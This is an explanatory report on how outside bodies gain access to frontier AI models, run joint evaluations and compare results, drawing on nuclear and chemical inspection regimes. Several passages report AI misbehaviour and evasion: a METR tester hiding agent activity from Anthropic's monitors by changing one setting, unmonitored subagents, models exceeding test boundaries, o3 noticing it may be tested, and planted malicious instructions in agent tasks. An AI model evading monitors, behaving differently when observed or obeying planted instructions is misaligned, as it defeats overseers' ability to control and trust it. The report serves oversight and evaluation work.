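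Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as programme director. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began and already knew the funded groups, so ARIA kept those relationships when the leader changed. DARPA's fixed terms bring in new ideas more often, but each new manager has to rebuild trust.

Under Ammann, the programme aims to prove the value of its tools in cybersecurity, where customers are easier to find than for a general theory of safe AI. In 2026 it opened a call for proposals, which applicants can submit at any time and ARIA reviews every quarter. An online service helps applicants find partners (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page). ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may fund none in a given quarter. This lets it wait for a good proposal instead of spending a fixed budget by a deadline, but small groups may hesitate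 to spend weeks on an application that may not be funded.

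## Securing access to models and facilities that members control

A grant can pay for researchers and computing time, but it doesn't entitle anyone to examine a company's unreleased model. The coordinating body has to negotiate for access, and the access it gets limits what its partners can find out. Suppose a tester asks a model to plan a cyberattack and the model refuses. The tester learns that the safeguards worked on this request, but not whether the model could plan the attack if they failed, or whether the company would notice if the model attempted an attack from inside the company's network.

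### What each level of access can show

| Access to | What an outsider can establish | Security it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the supplied version responds | Protected access keys and logs of their use |
| A version with weaker safeguards | What the model is able to do | A sealed test environment and vetted testers |
| Model internals and earlier versions | How a behaviour arose, and whether retraining brings out a hidden ability | Strong protection against theft, often on company premises |
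| Internal documents | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims | Confidentiality terms and control over copies |
| Staff and live systems | Whether safeguards work in daily use | Company laptops, activity logs and limits on what leaves the building |

Most outside testers work by sending queries over the internet. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of subjects including deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Even this level of access carries some risk. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways into an organisation, and that a leaked key can keep working for months.

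To find the most a model can do, testers need a version with weaker safeguards. OpenAI (2026) uses such versions for some cyber tests. In August it disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries, due to both the test set-up and the models' growing abilities. Testers should therefore try to break out of their own test environment before putting such a model in it.

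Model internals include the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, and the activations, which are the values it computes while answering. Researchers with this access can retrain a model to see whether it was hiding an ability. They can also compare versions saved during training, which matters because a worrying behaviour can appear partway through and no longer be visible later. The rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent during one stage of training. An intruder could do the most damage with this level of access, by stealing the weights or adding a backdoor.

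An outsider can use a company's documents to check its reasoning without repeating its experiments. For example, before OpenAI released its gpt-oss-120b model, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to make it dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed these experiments and made 17 recommendations about the method. However, OpenAI had defined a narrow scope for the review, and METR needed the company's approval to publish.

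The best evidence for deeper access comes from a trial in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. The employee found that changing a single software setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different tool, so most of it would probably escape monitoring. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitors also missed the activity of subagents, which an agent starts to do part of a task. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours. The trial involved one person at one company, and nobody ran a remote test for comparison, but a tester with only a query interface could hardly have found either problem.

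### What an access agreement has to settle

Access is much less useful if the agreement neglects the practical terms, as METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them two days at its offices, then two more visits to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, and 1.2 million entries that the agents had left on a message board. Three people reading only onsite would each have had to read about 67,000 entries a day. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in model queries. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team also could not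 query the model involved in the attack.

An agreement should list the claims being tested and give evaluators a quick way to ask for more material. It should say how long they have, what would justify an extension, and who pays for computing power. Free queries from the company save money, but they may let the company see what the evaluators are trying.

The publication clause determines whether anyone outside learns the result. A company may require approval of the whole report, or only the right to remove sensitive passages. Some agreements could include an exit clause that lets the company stop publication. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. Evaluators also need to know whom to tell if they find something dangerous, how soon that person must respond, and where to go next if nothing happens.

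Members can easily overlook renewal while they are getting on well. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published terms of programmes through which companies and foundations give researchers model queries, computing power or money. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers could publish. A coordinating body could ask for a notice period before a company withdraws, and for the right to finish and publish work already under way.

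### GovAI's seven questions

GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* on 21 September 2026. It is the most detailed proposal so far for giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. It sets out seven questions for a company and its evaluators to settle beforehand.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Any system or practice that affects risk | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment |
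| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of an employee who does similar work |
| How long should they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous period | Continuous |
| When should they assess? | Case by case, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra inquiries after serious incidents |
| What terms should apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
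| What should they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | No set person, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body |

The proposal concentrates on how companies use AI internally, because outsiders can see little of it. OpenAI had reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1 per cent of internal agent activity. However, the monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The reported figure did not show this gap, so an evaluator would have had to ask which activities the company had left out.

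Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check sources against one another. For example, a document may describe a careful review of every alarm, while the employee who does the reviews may admit to being weeks behind. They recommend a continuous presence because companies change their models and monitoring too quickly for an occasional visit to provide lasting assurance. Each American nuclear plant already has at least two resident government inspectors, and the largest American banks have examiners permanently onsite. Unannounced visits would make it harder for a company to tidy up beforehand, but vetting people and arranging secure access at short notice is expensive.

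Companies reasonably object that evaluators may overhear trade secrets and that their notes could end up in a court case. A company that volunteers also risks embarrassment that a more secretive rival avoids. The proposed safeguards include company laptops, limits on copying, and waiting periods before evaluators can join a competitor. The company could remove sensitive details from a report but not findings that are only embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues accept that some risk to a company's reputation will remain, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would provide little assurance.

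The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. METR now has six people at Anthropic, equal to about a fifth of its staff in April 2026. A body with few evaluators could use GovAI's fallback of periodic visits of flexible length, with further visits after incidents. Charnock and colleagues know of no trial in which embedded evaluators examined the security limits on agents, so this part of the proposal is less certain than the part on monitoring.

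### What the companies promised and what they signed

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training, according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged to adopt the idea of "independent evaluators with employee-like access" (The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

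Negotiations over publication were difficult. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though a person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company later became more open. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, including one with Apollo Research whose terms are detailed enough to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

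| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, after a promise of permanent access | Six people for four months |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
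| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Two reports, from which OpenAI can request redactions but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because METR's people may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share this information when an assessment requires it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

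Anthropic has three levels of agreement with evaluators, and METR's is the most generous. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. A graded system lets a company try out an unfamiliar evaluator at low risk, but readers need to know which level applied before they rely on a favourable report.

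Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The restriction on employee statements protects OpenAI from office rumours, but also makes candid interviews harder to use.

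Of the other three, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). This sounds closer to joint research than to an audit, although Goodfire will also publish results.

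Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, said METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought they might satisfy the White House Accord, but agreed that they fell short of the September pledge. That is a fair judgement on the published terms, since an ordinary employee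 does not need the company's approval to talk to each colleague.

### Working closely without becoming dependent

An evaluator who stays for years learns where to look, but may also come to like the people under assessment or hope for a job with them. Even one who wants neither still needs the company's cooperation next year. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which gives a rejected or ambitious evaluator a reason to seem agreeable. (Payment raises a similar problem, which belongs with the choice of auditors.)

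Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, requiring a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have assessed, and having colleagues from outside the embedded team review the findings. Such a review may be difficult at Anthropic, where even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, Clubic reports. The rule protects secrets but leaves fewer people able to notice if the team has become too trusting. One solution would be to give a small group of reviewers who are not based at Anthropic access to the team's work. A coordinating body could also assign evaluators to companies and rotate them, so that no evaluator depended on a single company.

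The host's employees can be vulnerable too. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Korbak believed the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

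Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The researchers' joint letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). All three feared that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking to outsiders, and that OpenAI might pull back from METR.

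OpenAI gave a quite different account in a statement on 9 October, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both may be partly true, because someone whose job is to share information with outsiders can easily disagree with an employer about what may be shared.

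OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, so the feared break did not happen. The damage to candour is harder to measure, since employees who have become more cautious are unlikely to say so. GovAI proposes a "safe harbour", in which the company would promise not to take legal action against evaluators who act in good faith within the agreed scope. Employees who deal with evaluators need similar protection. The agreement could name them, state what they may share, and designate someone who can answer questions about doubtful cases the same day.

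### Who designs a test and who can run it

An organisation can write most of a test and still be unable to run it. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs. Combining the two gives four positions:

| | Controls the infrastructure | Depends on others' infrastructure |
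|---|---|---|
| **Designs the test** | Constrained independence: limited mainly by resources | Dependent innovation: can plan a test but not sustain it alone |
| **Works to others' design** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration: supplies labour, data or some tasks |

The study covered African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. The researchers found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers independently classified every project using the same definitions, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They classified four as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence.

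Only two projects were highly independent, and both controlled their design and infrastructure. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to buy about 20 hours on advanced processors for a study of speech recognition. A South African university team studied sentiment in tweets with its own computers and some paid cloud services. Neither project needed a huge budget. In a Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans but did none of the analysis. The whole project ran on one ordinary graphics card, so more hardware alone would not have given the hospitals a role in the analysis.

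Adan and colleagues then checked whether the same division appeared among richer countries. They recorded what each of the ten members of the International Network did in its three published joint tests, which gave 29 records because the United States missed the third test. In all eight cases where a member led a test or part of one, it also ran models. In the 14 other cases where the member's role is known, it ran models in only five. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models, so national income cannot be the whole explanation.

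Kenya's role grew between the second and third tests. In the second, held in February 2025, its institute judged answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, held that July, it also built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other non-lead member to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own framework. Of the four non-lead members that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya had no record of running models. Kenya could bring a local risk to the Network's attention, but the reports do not show that it could repeat the test when a new model came out.

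Seven of the 29 records are blank because the report on the first test names only its three leaders. Published reports may also leave out work that a member did, and they cannot show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run models. Either may have preferred to specialise. The joint tests are only a partly independent check on the African findings, because Kenya's part in two of them also counts among the 12 projects.

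Adan and colleagues' main conclusion is that design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, as they acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their classification of infrastructure is also debatable. They say they treat provider credits as partial control, and do so for the South African company Lelapa AI, but they class three African-language benchmarks that relied largely on credits as having no control. Lelapa was testing a model it owned, which may explain the difference. If the three benchmarks also had partial control, the only projects left with design authority alone would be two reviews that ran no models.

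The distinction still helps a coordinating body decide what to ask for. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring. Participants should also be able to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. A small institute could start by rerunning its own tasks on its own account, even if a larger partner handles the rest.

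### How Britain lost early access for a time

UK AISI led part of each of the three joint tests and ran models in all of them. At least the first two tests used models such as Llama and Mistral Large, whose developers had released the weights, so nobody could withdraw access to them. For the most advanced closed models, the institute depends on the goodwill of American companies and, as it discovered in September 2026, of the American government.

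Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

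The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted time to secure its own systems first and had the same policy for every new frontier model from an American company. It is less certain that the request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it was, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The block was incomplete, since UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

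The British government lobbied Washington, and on 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

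UK AISI's money, skilled staff and years of working relationships with the companies did not prevent the interruption. An agreement with Anthropic alone might not have helped either, because a company will usually put its own government's wishes first. A body in this position should seek written terms from both the foreign government and the company, including notice before any change. It can also deal with companies in several countries and keep its tests working on models with public weights. Working on these models keeps staff in practice and means a test is ready when access returns, although the models usually trail the best closed ones by some months.

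## Making results from different testers comparable

Two institutes testing the same model can report different scores. If one finds that the model completes 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and the other finds 55 per cent, the cause could be chance, a software fault, different instructions or a slightly different version of the model. A coordinating body needs to know the cause before it combines the results or acts on them. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors faced this problem long before AI testers did, and both rely on networks of outside laboratories.

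### How the IAEA shares out nuclear samples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors take samples of the material a country has declared. They also take environmental samples, often by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, which can pick up traces of undeclared material. Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024), who work at the agency, report in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* that the agency's own laboratory at Seibersdorf, Austria, analyses nearly all the nuclear material but can handle at most 20 per cent of the environmental samples. The rest go to a network of 25 qualified laboratories from twelve countries and the European Commission.

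According to an older IAEA fact sheet, the agency's laboratory receives and screens every wipe before sharing samples with outside laboratories. It also replaces each label with a code, so an outside laboratory should not know which country its results could help clear or accuse.

The network has struggled to keep up with demand. Over about ten years the number of environmental samples doubled from 300 to 600 a year, while the number of laboratories hardly grew. The agency can analyse at most 120 of the 600 itself and has to send the rest elsewhere. By 2024 the average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019. Adding members could not solve this quickly, because a laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify.

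Some members help check the others' work. Savannah River National Laboratory in the United States has qualified both to analyse nuclear material and to help with reference materials and quality control, according to its *Network of Analytical Laboratories*. A reference material is a sample of known composition that laboratories use to check whether their instruments are reading correctly.

Laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser gives several of them the same item and compares their results. The IAEA's *Laboratory proficiency testing* explains that a laboratory must do this to be accredited under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. In one such comparison between 2007 and 2009, the Czech Republic's Central Analytical Laboratory, which works for the IAEA under contract, came second for accuracy among 26 laboratories.

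### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its inspectors analyse some samples on site. If they need outside analysis, they send portions to at least two independent laboratories, according to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a poster from about 2014. The inspectors divide each sample into eight portions. The inspected country keeps one, the inspectors use two, and five remain for outside laboratories, so there is usually some left to retest if the results conflict.

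The OPCW's laboratory does some analysis itself, but much of its work supports analysis done by others. It trains inspectors, runs the proficiency tests and helps maintain a database of more than 5,000 chemicals. Outside experts check new database entries, and the member states' Executive Council approves them. The OPCW also supplies a standard mixture for calibrating instruments. The IAEA's central laboratory, by contrast, does a large share of the routine analysis. The OPCW's arrangement shows that a coordinating body can keep quality control in-house without doing most of the testing itself.

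To receive real samples, a laboratory must be accredited, have taken at least three of the last five proficiency tests, and have earned three As, or two As and a B, in its own last three. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries in March 2026, four of them temporarily suspended. Four of the 29 had a C or D among their last three grades. A single C stops a laboratory from receiving real samples until three later tests have replaced it, which takes about 18 months at two tests a year. The laboratory can still do other work for the OPCW during that time.

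The test that ended in March 2026 shows how strict the grading is. A South Korean defence laboratory prepared samples containing seven added chemicals, a Spanish one helped to mark the answers, and the OPCW graded both on this work. Of the 25 laboratories that took the test for a grade, twelve got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D (OPCW, 2026). Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because it did not supply enough data to prove that any of them was there. Five of the eight Bs came from weak evidence for the same chemical, which suggests a gap in common methods more than carelessness at one laboratory.

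Participants discussed the draft results with the organisers and had two weeks to comment. Any laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and its remedy in writing before it can take the next test. New laboratories can start with an easier competency test and exchange staff with an experienced partner, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories worked on which case, so it is harder to put pressure on them.

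### The first joint AI test

The AI institutes had no comparable system when they ran their first joint test in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights. They wanted to learn how to test together, not to discover anything new about the model, so it did not matter to them that some of the tests were probably too easy to separate good models. Their specialists met weekly, recorded their settings and tried two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. The report by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gives these scores:

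| Institute | GSM8K (mathematics) | SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6% | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5% | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, prescriptive instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 percentage points below the American one.

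The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was output parsing, which is how the scoring program finds the final answer in several lines of reasoning. For instance, a program that looks for "18" may mark "$18.00" wrong even though the answer is correct. The other was the limit on how much text the model could produce, which, if too low, can cut the model off before it states its answer.

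Fixing these problems raised Singapore's score to 96.2 per cent and cut its apparent error rate from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent. More than 60 per cent of the errors Singapore first recorded therefore came from these problems rather than from the model. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same problems would have made the model look safer than it was.

The SQuAD 2.0 scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. This test asks questions about short passages, including some that the passage cannot answer. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

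F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the correct answer is "Henry Ford" and the model outputs "industrialist Henry Ford", precision is two-thirds, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. A prompt that asks for the shortest possible answer could therefore raise the F1 score without improving the model's understanding.

The American team spent extra time improving its prompt and got a score 9.4 points higher than the British team's. It had changed both the instructions and the reasoning method, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Both scores are valid, and the British one is closer to what a casual user might get. But safety testers usually want to know what the model can do for someone who works at it, and the American score is a better guide to that.

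The American institute also ran a test of general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The institutes concluded that native speakers should help design such tests. They also discussed registering their methods in advance and reporting the range of scores that different prompts produce.

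### When two results agree

Laboratories need a rule for deciding whether two results are close enough. A common one in proficiency testing is the Eₙ score:

Eₙ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) ÷ √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²).

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is a margin around a result that contains the true value about 95 per cent of the time. It is usually twice the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error. The results agree acceptably if Eₙ is between −1 and 1.

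The pilot report does not define its ± margins, and the verdict on the British and American mathematics scores depends on what they mean. If they are already expanded, then

Eₙ = (96.4 − 94.8) ÷ √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 1.6 ÷ 0.78 = 2.05,

which is a clear disagreement. If they are standard errors, both need doubling, and

Eₙ = 1.6 ÷ √(1.0² + 1.2²) = 1.6 ÷ 1.56 = 1.02.

The second reading is probably right. GSM8K's usual test set has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of a 94.8 per cent score is √(0.948 × 0.052 ÷ 1,319), or 0.6 percentage points. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the American score. The two results are therefore on the borderline, and rounding alone could put them on either side.

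Singapore's team gave no margin of error, but one can be estimated roughly from the number of questions. With that estimate, the absolute Eₙ between its first result and the American result was about 3.4, and it fell to about 0.1 after the correction. A routine Eₙ check would have caught the fault even if the three teams had not been meeting every week.

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent, but the institutes used the same questions. If the set happened to contain unusually easy problems, both scores would rise together. This shared luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the formula allows for too much chance variation and makes Eₙ too small. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the denominator should be

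√(*U*₁² + *U*₂² − 2*rU*₁*U*₂).

With the doubled margins and an invented correlation of 0.5, Eₙ rises from 1.02 to 1.44, which is no longer borderline. Comparing the answers question by question would be better still. A difference of 1.6 points on 1,319 questions is about 21 questions, few enough for someone to read them all.

Agreement does not show that either result is right. If the answer key is wrong, everyone who uses it will make the same error and Eₙ will not detect it. In a chemical test, the organiser can compare each laboratory's result with a known quantity, but nobody knows an AI model's true score in the same way, and different prompts may measure different things. For the British and American reading scores, Eₙ is 9.4 even with doubled margins, but that only confirms that the prompts mattered.

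### Testing in ten languages

The second joint exercise, early in 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to get round safeguards. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and then people who knew the language judged it again.

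Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. Averaged across languages, human raters judged 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The judge model disagreed with the human raters on 18.9 per cent of Japanese responses and 15 per cent of Telugu ones, and on more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge model rated acceptable because of the warning. Two institutes' scores could therefore differ simply because one used the judge model and the other used human raters.

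Translation changed the test in less obvious ways. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by Canadian law. One prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* lost its purpose because the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. Adaptation makes each test more realistic but the tests less alike, so a lower score in one language could mean weaker safeguards or harder questions.

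The exercise included few repeat runs and few human reviewers for most languages. Some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. But Australia and Japan ran independent tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether the computing set-up affected the results, much as chemists send one sample to two laboratories.

### Testing agents

Agents are harder to compare because they use tools and take many steps, any of which can go wrong. In the third exercise, held in July 2025, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the exercise the Network's largest so far.

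The absence of the United States left the Network without one of the three institutes that had learned in 2024 to find each other's mistakes, although the testers still used an American version of one hacking benchmark. The list of participants in the second exercise also omits the United States, but Adan and colleagues counted it as absent only from the third.

For the first part, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third kind was vague enough to cause an accident, such as a request to email someone who shared a name with several other people. Refusing was the right response only to the first kind. France's team concluded that a single pass rate was extremely hard to interpret and that each kind of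 task needed its own.

One agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. The two other models used as judges disagreed with people more often than the judge in the second exercise had. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In some cases an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted starting the task as a failure, but a judge model passed the agent because it hadn't finished.

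Agents could also seem cautious when they were only failing at the task. In Farsi, they often left harmful tasks unfinished because they could not get the translated tools to work. The Canadian team expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which caused failures unrelated to safety.

People also used the label "not applicable" differently. Some chose it readily, while others felt they had to decide between pass and fail. The report is also inconsistent about the first agent's pass rate in English, which is 57.1 per cent in Canada's chapter and 60 per cent in France's, perhaps because one chapter left out the unclassifiable tasks.

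The hacking part came closer to a controlled experiment. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office agreed on a baseline for two models, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. They used 40 difficult tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode. Changing the benchmark affected success far more than rewording the prompt or removing a single tool.

A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's. (The report's detailed analysis and summary are inconsistent about which model was affected.) Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million led to almost no extra solved tasks, but a stronger model might have made better use of the extra tokens.

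Repeating each task mattered a great deal because results varied between attempts. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. Two institutes that each ran the tasks once could easily have got different results without either making a mistake. The estimates became steadier over the first five attempts, and the next five made little further difference.

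Some failures came from the test environment. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts on Intercode and 13 per cent of the other's. Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have got round these problems, but that the scores may still be too low. They recommend checking that every task can be solved, trying settings on a few tasks first, and setting the text limit high enough that raising it further makes no difference.

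### The Network's common guidance

After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the Network's members agreed that evaluators should make their evaluations repeatable, state their uncertainty and explain their methods. They did not agree on how flexible a standard report form should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They completed their first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in 2026.

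*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing tests of ability with automatic scoring. It does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, how to build new tests or how to interpret results. These are some of the hardest parts of safety testing, and two of the three joint exercises dealt with safeguards or agents. The Network plans to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

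The guidance settles the question that the SQuAD 2.0 scores raised. Evaluators should use the same scoring method for every model they compare, but they may use different prompts to find out the most each model can do. They should also compare judge models' scores with human scores on a sample of answers. They should keep complete logs and record the model version, its provider, the exact version of the test code and every setting. With such records, the three institutes could have found Singapore's scoring fault much sooner.

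Evaluators who improve their prompts using the same questions they report results on will overstate a model's ability. The guidance therefore suggests dividing a test into two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run. It presents these shares as a starting point and notes that the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

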